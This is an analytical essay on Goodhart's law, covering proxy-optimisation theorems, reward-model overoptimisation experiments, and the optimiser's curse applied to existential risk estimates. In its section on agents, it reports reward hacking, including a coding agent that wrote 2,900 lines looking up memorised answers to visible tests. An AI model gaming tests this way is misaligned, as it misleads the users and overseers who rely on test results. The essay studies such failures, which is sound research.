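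El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a goal that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a discrepancy that follows a power law. If the discrepancy is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger value *x* with probability (0.1/*x*)^2.5, proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.89 across all the options. This is the same as in the bell-curve example, so a statistician could not tell the two measures apart from the correlation alone. The table shows the average goal under each, but on different scales, because the bell-curve goal has no upper limit and the other cannot exceed 1.

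| Options kept | Average goal, bell-curve errors | Average goal, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 10 per cent | 3.14 | 0.90 |
| Top 1 per cent | 4.77 | 0.76 |
| Top 0.1 per cent | 6.02 | 0.63 |
| Top 0.01 per cent | 7.08 | 0.55 |

With heavy-tailed errors, selection works well up to about the top tenth, after which stricter selection gradually undoes the gain. In the limit, the average returns to 0.50, the same as picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this strong Goodhart because the correlation is negative while the average falls. Under the 2025 definitions, it is weak Goodhart because 0.50 is not the minimum.

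The correlation turns negative because a worse option needs a larger error to reach the threshold, and the larger the required error, the further power-law errors tend to exceed it. With a threshold of 2, an option worth 0.8 needs an error of at least 1.2, and errors of at least that size average 2.0. An option worth 0.2 needs an error of at least 1.8, and those errors average 3.0. When they reach the threshold, the better option therefore scores 2.8 on average and the worse one 3.2.

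Exponential errors are the boundary case between the two patterns. If the errors in the same example followed an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, the average goal would rise to about 0.90 and stay there however high the threshold went, so further selection would be useless but harmless.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general versions for discrepancies that are independent of the goal. If the discrepancy has a tail thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's average value rises without limit. If the discrepancy has a heavy tail and the goal's tail is lighter by a sufficient margin, the goal's average value falls back to where it began. They call this outcome catastrophic, although it is only as bad as not optimising at all.

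The effect of optimising for a proxy depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy between goal and proxy has the heavier tail. When both follow power laws and the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation between proxy and goal approaches 1 as selection gets stricter. Someone who thinks a few projects are worth thousands of times as much as a typical one therefore has a good reason to select hard, unless the errors in estimating the projects' worth vary even more than their worth does.

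If a proxy's errors are independent of true value, even the most extreme selection on that proxy does no worse on average than choosing at random. Among options with the same error, raising the threshold can remove only those with the lowest true value, so the average true value of the rest cannot fall below the average for all the options.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb. If proxy and goal have a correlation of *ρ*, keeping a smaller share of options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counterproductive. For a correlation of 0.9 that share is about half, and safely picking the top 1 per cent would take a correlation of 0.99995. Few real measures come close to that, so the rule would forbid most competitive funding. However, it is too crude to use as a limit. It gives 52 per cent for the heavy-tailed example in the table, where the average goal kept improving until about the top tenth.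 In one of their own cases, with heavy tails on both sides, the rule gives a limit of about one option in 256, but the harm began only at about one in four million. The rule is more useful as a warning that a high correlation across ordinary options is poor evidence about extreme ones.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Errors in judging a plan very likely depend on the plan itself. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. A reviewer of the essay went further and called it implausible that the errors are independent of the plan, because people usually worry about proxies that work in ordinary circumstances and behave quite differently elsewhere. Attempts to prevent unprecedented disasters are an obvious example, since they have the most at stake and the least evidence behind them.

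When a proxy's errors depend on the goal, picking the options that score highest can do worse than choosing at random. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and the options with the least value are most prone to enormous errors. In one version, proxy and goal have a correlation of about 0.65, which many officials would consider good. The best 1.2 per cent of options by score average about 3.6 on the goal, but the top one in 900 average 1.1, barely better than chance, and the top one in 8,000 average about 0.001. This collapse is strong Goodhart on either definition, and it can't be detected from the scores alone because they rise throughout.

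In the same example, a lighter tail surprisingly does more damage. For a high threshold *m*, the average goal is close to (*η*/*m*)^(*k*−1), where *η* is the smallest possible error and a larger *k* means a lighter tail. With *η* = 1 and *m* = 100, the average goal is about one millionth when *k* = 4 and one hundred-millionth when *k* = 5. This happens because a lighter tail makes an error of 100 rarer, so only options of still lower value are likely to produce one.

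However, that comparison holds the threshold fixed. About one option in a million scores above 100 when *k* = 4, and about one in a hundred million when *k* = 5. A ministry usually decides how many projects to fund, not what score they must reach. If it funds the same tiny share in both cases, it ends up with about the same average. The result is a good reason to ask which options tend to have the large errors, but it does not mean that heavy-tailed errors are safer.

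Selection can also go wrong when a panel's scores are right on average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, but have the heaviest tails for the worst options. As the score required for selection rises, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. A panel might overrate and underrate dangerous schemes by equal amounts on average, and strict enough selection would still pick the most dangerous ones, because they occasionally get an absurdly high score.

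Thin-tailed errors do not guarantee good results either. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The panel scores middling options, those between −1 and 1, with bell-curve errors that have a standard deviation of 2, and it scores all other options exactly. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a middling option with a large error than from an exceptional one, so the ministry almost never picks an exceptional option. Kwa and colleagues say the average goal value tends to 0 as the score rises, but it tends to 1, the top of the middling range.

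A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests how such errors might arise in practice. They modelled a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what it has already shown. The measure used to compare versions of the system underestimated that drift. Across 100,000 versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang present this result as suggestive, not as evidence about real platforms. But a policy on nuclear weapons or AI also changes the behaviour it was designed for, so it could create the same kind of feedback.

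### What the proxy leaves out

A measure with no random error can still fail because it omits something. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes. People want more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. People give a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes, and the machine shifts resources until the proxy is as high as possible.

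Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not yet have converged. This argument does not assume that the machine is hostile to the omitted attributes.

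Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true goal is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the platform starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 16. The designers can measure only revenue and engagement, so they use the sum of those two as the proxy. At first, raising the proxy also raises the total, because the platform had neglected both attributes. The total peaks at 20, when all four attributes reach 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise, so the system keeps increasing it. If the attributes cannot fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being. The proxy is then at its maximum, but the total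 has fallen to 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

The harm from driving omitted attributes to their minimum depends on how bad that minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that doing so may not be a mistake. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can grow without limit. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns contribute to such losses, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further loss of well-being does more harm.

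For the ministry with £1 billion, the model implies that a score covering only pandemics and nuclear war would eventually leave no money for AI. That would be tolerable if others were paying for such work, but serious if nobody else were. The argument also applies only to resources that the risks compete for. Vaccine research and missile diplomacy compete for the ministry's money but hardly for the same scientists, so a score that left one out would not necessarily leave it without staff.

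Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes can prevent the loss. The machine can hold the omitted attributes at their present levels, or people can revise the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most at the margin. Revision works only if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with the people correcting it. Both remedies are harder to apply to distant catastrophes. Holding the omitted attributes steady requires noticing changes in things nobody wrote down, and a ministry that gets no feedback for fifty years cannot see how things stand, which it must do to revise the proxy.

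Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, find that outcomes similarly improve and then worsen as the optimiser becomes more capable. They compare a highly capable agent, which pursues a fixed proxy based on outcomes, with an agent that acts at random. The random agent is useless but fairly safe; for example, a robot with an untrained controller falls over. Under their conditions, the capable agent does much worse than the random one unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

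The result depends heavily on one of those conditions, that a world arranged to suit an arbitrary objective would almost always be far worse than the present one. This is plausible for a machine able to rearrange the world, but much less so for a committee choosing between vaccine programmes, whose worst option would probably just waste money.

### A proxy that is never far wrong

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, has objected that arguments of this kind misplace the danger. Suppose the proxy score of every option is within *e* of its true value. Then the option with the highest score is worth at most 2*e* less than the best option, however many options there are. If the best option is worth 10 and *e* is 1, that option scores at least 9. The highest-scoring option must also score at least 9, so it is worth at least 8.

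Pursuing a proxy is therefore harmless if the proxy is never more than slightly wrong. Wentworth concludes that real cases of Goodhart's law involve proxies that are accurate in familiar conditions but not even roughly accurate outside them. UBS's risk figures fit this description well.

The bound is compatible with the theorems about tails. A heavy-tailed discrepancy has no largest value, so no finite *e* covers it. A normally distributed discrepancy has no largest value either, but it is harmless when it is independent of the goal, so bounded error is sufficient for safety but not necessary. The bound also applies to any restricted set of options. If officials know that their measure is accurate to within *e* for programmes of a familiar kind and size, they can safely maximise within that group, though they give up any better options outside it.

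For catastrophic risk, *e* would have to be very small for the guarantee to be useful. Suppose a model estimates humanity's chance of surviving the century to within one percentage point for every possible policy, which would be remarkably accurate. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate could still leave the chance of survival two percentage points below the best achievable. In a world of eight billion people, that difference amounts to 160 million expected deaths. It is probably also larger than the improvement most policies could achieve, so the guarantee would not help anyone choose between them.

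*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains an extreme example of the same problem. An agent can pursue a goal that gives a large reward, *M*, but each attempt commits it to a very long spell in an ordinary state. The proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at a stepping stone on the way, where it wrongly gives *M*/20. The agent's best strategy under the proxy is to stay on the stepping stone forever. Wentworth's bound still holds and limits the average loss to *M*/10 per step. But attempts take so long that no strategy could average that much true reward, so the bound allows the agent to lose all of it. For the bound to be useful, the proxy's error must be small compared with the average reward at stake in the choice, not just with the largest single reward.

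### The tails of real risk estimates

These results don't establish which case applies to estimates of catastrophic risk. Learning how the errors behave at the extremes would require comparing extreme estimates with the true values. Kwa and colleagues were at least able to draw tens of thousands of scores from the models that developers use to train chatbots and look at the shape of the distribution. Nobody can do that for programmes to prevent extinction, because their true values never become known. Majka and El-Mhamdi also leave unsolved the case in which goal and discrepancy both have heavy tails and depend on each other, which may well be the realistic case for global disasters.

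Writing about general-purpose AI in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that not knowing whether the tails are heavy is a reason for caution. They say nobody can work out the tails in advance, because doing so would require a mathematical description of the very goal that people cannot write down. This seems right. They also say that strong Goodhart is a plausible default, since the discrepancy between proxy and goal can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. This is an intuition that the theorems do not establish, because most of them cover particular distributions with independent errors, and not knowing whether a tail is heavy is no evidence that it is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives the intuition some support, but only where the omitted dimensions compete for resources with the ones the proxy includes.

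An estimate of the chance of survival cannot be wrong by more than 1, so its error has no heavy tail in the strict sense. But a ministry comparing bids usually multiplies a probability by the number of lives at stake and by the share of the risk that a project would remove, then divides by the cost. Each factor can be several times too high or too low. When many such errors multiply together, their product tends towards a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve), which has a heavy tail.

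Strict selection could still work. Suppose the true values of projects are also log-normal, and that their logarithms have a variance of 4 while those of the errors have a variance of 1. This is the earlier bell-curve example in logarithms. If a typical project is worth 1, a project with an estimated value of 1,000 is worth about 375 on average, and one with an estimated value of a million is worth about 94,000. The second estimate is more than ten times too high, but the ministry should still fund that project because it is worth about 250 times as much as the first.

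The damage comes from a different kind of error, which can give a worthless project an enormous score. Someone might misplace a decimal point, or credit a project with preventing a disaster that could never happen. If even a few bids contain such mistakes, and the mistakes have a heavier tail than the true values, those bids will eventually fill the top of the list. Making every estimate slightly more accurate would not remove these mistakes. The ministry would do better to have someone outside the panel recalculate the scores of the top bids from scratch before funding any of them.

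## What experiments on AI systems show

Unlike officials who try to prevent extinction, researchers who train AI systems can check a proxy against the goal. They can choose the goal, give a system a proxy for it, increase the optimisation pressure step by step, and measure both the proxy and the goal at each step.

### Optimising against a learned judge

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and engineers train a "reward model" to predict those preferences. They then adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly on the reward model, which is a proxy for people's judgement. Directly measuring the gap between the reward model's scores and people's judgement would take an enormous number of new human comparisons.

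Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by using a large reward model in place of the people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored them.

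The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot wrote *n* answers to a question and the researchers kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the chatbot itself to score higher, so that it produced answers the original would hardly ever have written. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

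To describe this, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far the chatbot had moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new chatbot gives every answer with the same probability as the original and grows as the probabilities differ. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, these curves fit the gold score:

- best-of-*n* sampling: *d* × (*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d* × (*α* − *β* log *d*)

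Here *α* reflects how much the gold score gains at the start, and *β* how quickly the gain wears away. The curve for best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For illustration, if *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the peak comes from choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and the whole gain is lost only when choosing the best of about 200 billion. Reinforcement learning covers large distances much more easily, because each training step starts from the chatbot that the last step produced. It also needs more distance for the same effect, so *d* is a poor way to compare the two methods.

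The researchers guessed the formula for best-of-*n* from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies gave better gold scores, and those scores held up better as optimisation increased. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

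Independent bell-curve errors cannot explain these results, because the gold score would have kept rising, as in the benign case described earlier. Gao and colleagues attributed the results mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. They doubted that their models could manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can.

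The gold model stood in for human labellers, so the experiment leaves out any difference between the labels people give and what they actually want. That difference can be large. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

How far a proxy can usefully be optimised depends on how much information about the goal went into it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-*n* experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the *n* that gave the highest gold score. The gain in gold score at that *n* grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log *M*), going from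 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only about 40 per cent.

The slow growth is more certain than its exact formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log *M* fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation against 99.2 per cent, while curves based on *M* or √*M* fitted badly. In the mathematical model behind the experiment, the KL divergence worth using also grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as much evidence about the goal justifies only slightly more optimisation.

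### When a penalty for straying fails

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation by subtracting from the proxy score a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the chatbot's answers close to the kind the reward model learned from. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect as stopping the training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it, though the researchers thought this result might depend on their settings.

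Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, a penalty on KL divergence may not limit the damage from optimising the proxy. Training can then raise the average proxy score arbitrarily high while keeping the KL divergence from the original model arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose that, before training, a fraction 1/*t*³ of a chatbot's answers get a proxy score above *t*. Answers scoring above 1,000 are then one in a billion. If training makes them one in a hundred, the average score rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is only about 0.15. If training instead makes answers scoring above a million appear once in 100,000 times, the average rises by the same amount and the divergence is about 0.0003. The other 99,999 answers are no better than before, so users gain nothing. With an exponential tail, where a fraction e^(−*t*) of answers score above *t*, either change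 would raise the average by about 10, but the divergence would also be about 10. Quantilisation, choosing at random from a top-scoring share of options, would prevent these misleading gains because it caps how much more likely any answer can become.

The theorem shows that such chatbots exist, but not that training would find one. So Kwa and colleagues examined two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, called Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 strings of random word fragments, and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous, but random text is an unrealistic starting point.

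They also searched for strings that would get unusually high scores from Starling. The best one scored about 2.2, against an average of 0.3. Using it for one answer in a hundred would have raised the average by only about 0.02, and the string was so improbable that this would have produced a KL divergence of 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it cannot rule out a heavy tail.

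These measurements don't explain why Gao and colleagues' gold score fell, because light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal should not have lowered it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, since answers that exploit a proxy may also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, might have had heavier tails than the ones Kwa and colleagues tested. Majka and El-Mhamdi have since called for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications.

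Capping the proxy score would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading system with capped rewards, which has no incentive to pursue enormous gains or avoid enormous losses. Similarly, a risk agency that counted no more than a million deaths from any one event would have less erratic scores, but it would treat a global catastrophe as no worse than a regional one.

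### Passing the tests without doing the job

Newer experiments study agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. The usual worry about agents is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was meant to track. In programming, the measure is typically a set of automated tests, because agents write more code than anyone can read.

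*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping records one at a time, while a hidden test might check both in a single query. The written instructions covered all of this, so a program that followed them would pass both sets. The difference between the two pass rates measures the gap between proxy and goal.

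Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden results under three ways of organising its search for a solution. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines. The 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in length, but length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

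In the most blatant case of gaming, an agent that was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine, produced 2,900 lines that looked up memorised answers to the visible tests. But much of the gap might be ordinary incompetence, since combining features is harder than building them separately. Zhao and colleagues found that weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect from incompetence. A customer who trusts the visible tests is misled either way, but better models would fix the incompetence and might still game the tests.

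Longer searches did not remove the gap between the visible and hidden scores, and the worst gaps often grew. This is weaker evidence of harm than the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold scores, because the gap can widen even when both scores are improving, if the visible score improves faster. Measuring an agent's intent is even harder. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) describes current methods for evaluating reward hacking as underdeveloped and notes that they often rely on another AI system to read the agent's reasoning afterwards.

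### Losing track of one need among several

The agents in *SpecBench* could raise the proxy without reaching the goal. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) designed tests in which that was impossible, because the actions that earned the most reward were also the ones the designers wanted. They gave two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten runs of 100 steps each on every test. At every step the model received the full history of the run, the state of each objective, and a separate reward or penalty for each objective.

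In one test, each model had to keep a single need, similar to the level of food in the body, close to a target despite random changes. Both models usually managed this. They did much worse with two needs, even though the needs did not affect each other.

In one run, GPT-4o mini ended with one need 3 units above its target and the other 10,978 above. The model earned one point for each unit it consumed and, once a need was more than 10 units above its target, lost ten points for each unit of excess. On step 99 it consumed 325 units of the second resource, earning 325 points and incurring a penalty of 109,840. In another run, the same model behaved sensibly for about 40 steps before one need began to rise out of control.

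In a different test, the model had to accumulate two goods, with a limit of ten units per step. The more it had of a good, the less each additional unit was worth. Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with 110 and 120 units and ended it with 1,076 and 154. By the end, each step earned less than one point of reward and incurred a 460-point penalty for imbalance. Even without those penalties, an equal split would have earned about a third more over the run. Hinting in the instructions that balance was needed improved performance, but GPT-4o mini still finished one run with 125 units of one good and 1,105 of the other.

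The models neglected some aims even though they were shown all of them, which suggests that showing a decision-maker several aims may not prevent the pursuit of only one. This is not quite Goodhart's law, because the measures the models saw were accurate and complete.

The worst run seems less purposeful than the runaway optimisers that Pihlakas and Kuriakose say the failures resemble. From step 31 the model consumed 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 325, with a few interruptions. The published rules set no upper limit on consumption, so a system trying to maximise it could have taken a million units at once. Adding five each time looks more like continuing a pattern, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose list as a possible explanation. They also suggest that training may encourage models to add objectives together, so that a large gain on one appears to make up for neglecting another.

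The tests show that these failures happen but not how often, because the paper reports selected runs and gives no overall failure rate. Some runs went well throughout. Newer models may do better, but drift on long tasks has not gone away. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats "goal drift", a gradual departure from the original objective, as a recognised failure and trains a separate agent to watch for it and correct it.

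### Wrong goals or inconsistent behaviour

If powerful systems fail because they consistently pursue a wrong goal, their failures will all push in the same direction. If they fail through inconsistency, the results will look more like industrial accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

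error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. One measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors cancel out on average scores 1.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every task. Incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still much more incoherent, with little difference in accuracy.

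Model size had mixed effects. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

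Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when variance falls. If a model's total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its variance falls from 0.10 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 25 to 60 per cent, although the model has become more accurate and more consistent.

The measure can also hide the runaway behaviour that worries people. Suppose a system holds a need exactly on target in nine runs out of ten and lets it climb steadily to 1,000 units too high in the tenth. Its average is 100 too high, so the squared bias is 10,000, while the average squared error is 100,000. Variance makes up the other 90 per cent of the error, so by this definition the system is 90 per cent incoherent, even though its one failure was a steady climb. *BioBlue* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can therefore both be right, because a failure may be orderly within a run and still be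 unpredictable from one run to the next.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their tasks give this conclusion only limited support in relation to Goodhart's law, because correct answers and unit tests left little room for a badly specified goal. They acknowledge this, and warn that when the training objective is wrong, that error could come to dominate as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. They also found that averaging several attempts at the science questions reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. Averaging would therefore not correct a mistaken objective, and it doesn't help after an irreversible action.

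### From laboratories to ministries

Gao and colleagues could see where the gold score began to fall, but officials in charge of a risk budget see only the proxy score, which kept rising in those experiments after the gold score had peaked. Officials therefore have reason to limit how hard they optimise the proxy, but they cannot learn from the experiments where their own peak lies.

People usually apply less optimisation pressure than these experiments do. Choosing the best of 50 bids corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.9, compared with 10 for the best of 60,000 answers. This is reassuring only if the bids are honest. Applicants who adapt their bids to the panel's scoring are doing something closer to reinforcement learning, and over several funding rounds their bids could move far from the kinds of projects on which the scores were tested.

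Laboratories can also collect more information about the goal. Gao and colleagues calculate that periodically replacing the proxy with a newly trained one should raise the final gold score, assuming each new proxy is as good as the last. For existential catastrophes, there are no new results to train on. In Aouad and colleagues' model, optimisation can produce no gain when there are no comparisons. This is too pessimistic for real officials, because the model assumes that comparisons are the only source of knowledge about the options. An official who has never seen a civilisation-ending pandemic still knows that a vaccine that fails in animals is a poor choice.

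In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running AI agents and found that a single verdict at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task gets longer. Researchers have responded by scoring intermediate steps. A ministry can do the same with milestones, but every milestone is another proxy. Chen and colleagues also point out that an agent's training and evaluation scores may be based on the same mistaken idea of progress. In government, this could happen if the people who set the milestones also judged whether the programme was working.

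The hidden tests in *SpecBench* are easier to copy. A health department might pass separate inspections of its laboratories, vaccine stores and hospitals and still fail in an outbreak, when the laboratories have to identify a virus before anyone knows which vaccine to send to which hospital. An unannounced exercise that needed all three to work together would expose the fault, provided outsiders wrote the scenario and changed it each year. The exercise would still test only the response to an outbreak small enough to simulate.

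## Why the top-ranked risk is probably overestimated

A ministry that cannot rehearse the end of civilisation could rank the threats instead. It would ask a panel to estimate the probability that each threat will destroy humanity, then spend most of its money on the top-ranked one. The top estimate would probably be too high, even if the panel members were honest, careful and no more inclined to alarm than to complacency. This is the form of regressional failure that occurs when someone picks the single option that looks best. James Smith and Robert Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named it the optimiser's curse in 2006.

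### Three options worth nothing

Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduce Smith and Winkler's simplest example, a choice between three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate has an independent random error, which follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Any one estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the chooser takes the highest of the three, which averages 0.85. Since every option is worth zero, the chooser's average disappointment is also 0.85. It rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a figure of about 2 for thirty.

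The top-ranked option can be overestimated on average even when nobody is biased or gaming the estimates, as a short proof in Ben-Haim's notes shows. The option the chooser picks has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best option, or the chooser would not have picked it, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's error averages zero, so the picked option's error averages zero or more. It averages more than zero whenever a worse option sometimes ranks first by chance.

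Errors that all the options share inflate the top estimate less than independent errors do. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times in four, and the top estimate is 5 too high on average. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the top estimate's average error is zero.

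The curse also weakens as the options become more different. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, gave figures for three options with evenly spaced true values and the same errors as before:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33 per cent |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73 per cent |
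| 2 | 0.21 | 92 per cent |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98 per cent |

A published correction fixed a mistake in the 2006 paper's simulation that had made the curse look too mild. For a gap of 1, the paper had put the overestimate at only 0.22.

The overestimate is largest in the top row, where the choice does no harm because the options are equally good. As the statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse makes people too optimistic about what they have chosen, but it doesn't mean they chose badly.

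### A hundred imaginary threats

On 11 June 2026 the pseudonymous blogger titotal applied the idea to human extinction in an EA Forum essay, *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* The essay describes a simulation in which a researcher estimates the probability of each of 100 threats and ranks them.

The true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of one in ten million, so only a tenth as many threats exceed a probability ten times as high. About ninety of the hundred threats fall below one in a million, and only about one exceeds one in 100,000. The researcher's estimate of each threat is its true probability multiplied or divided by a random factor, which is less than 100 about 68 per cent of the time. The simulation caps estimates at 100 per cent.

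In one run, the researcher's top threat had an estimated probability of 6.64 per cent and a true probability of 0.00002 per cent, which was about the median for the whole list. Many of the most dangerous threats were in the bottom half of the ranking. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was about 60,000-fold.

This number depends largely on the inputs. Measured in powers of ten, the standard deviation is about 0.4 for the true probabilities and 2 for the errors, so the threats are ranked mostly by their errors. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. For the errors, that is five powers of ten, or a factor of 100,000. The result is a little lower because the top threat doesn't always have the largest error. A commenter, dan.pandori, objected that the parameters fully explained the result, and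 thought the range of true probabilities was much too narrow and the errors were probably too wide.

In the essay, the overestimate falls to about 1,000-fold with 10 threats instead of 100, and rises to about a million-fold with 1,000 threats. Each extra power of ten in the typical error multiplies the overestimate by roughly 100. Raising the exponent to 4 makes little difference, but lowering it to 1.5 noticeably reduces the overestimate because it spreads out the true probabilities. A researcher who underestimates every threat a thousandfold on average still overestimates the top-ranked one at least tenfold. In reply to dan.pandori, titotal both spread out the true probabilities and reduced the errors, and the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

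Some combinations of settings remove the curse, and others raise the overestimate to a trillion. According to the essay, nobody can validate the model, because nobody knows the true probabilities, and the real overestimate could be orders of magnitude higher or lower than 50,000. The essay also argues that these threats are worth preventing even if they are very unlikely to kill everyone.

### How well the model fits real threats

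The power law is the weakest of the model's assumptions. The essay justifies it by noting that the sizes of earthquakes, wars, floods and terrorist attacks often follow power laws. But as the essay acknowledges, each of those laws covers a single kind of event, whereas the simulation compares different kinds, such as earthquakes and rogue AI. Another commenter, Jack_S, complained that the model excludes high-probability threats from the start and gives the researcher no way to learn from evidence. If the power law is wrong, the top estimate could still easily be too high, because Smith and Winkler's proof does not require the options to come from a common distribution, but the factor of 60,000 does depend on the power law.

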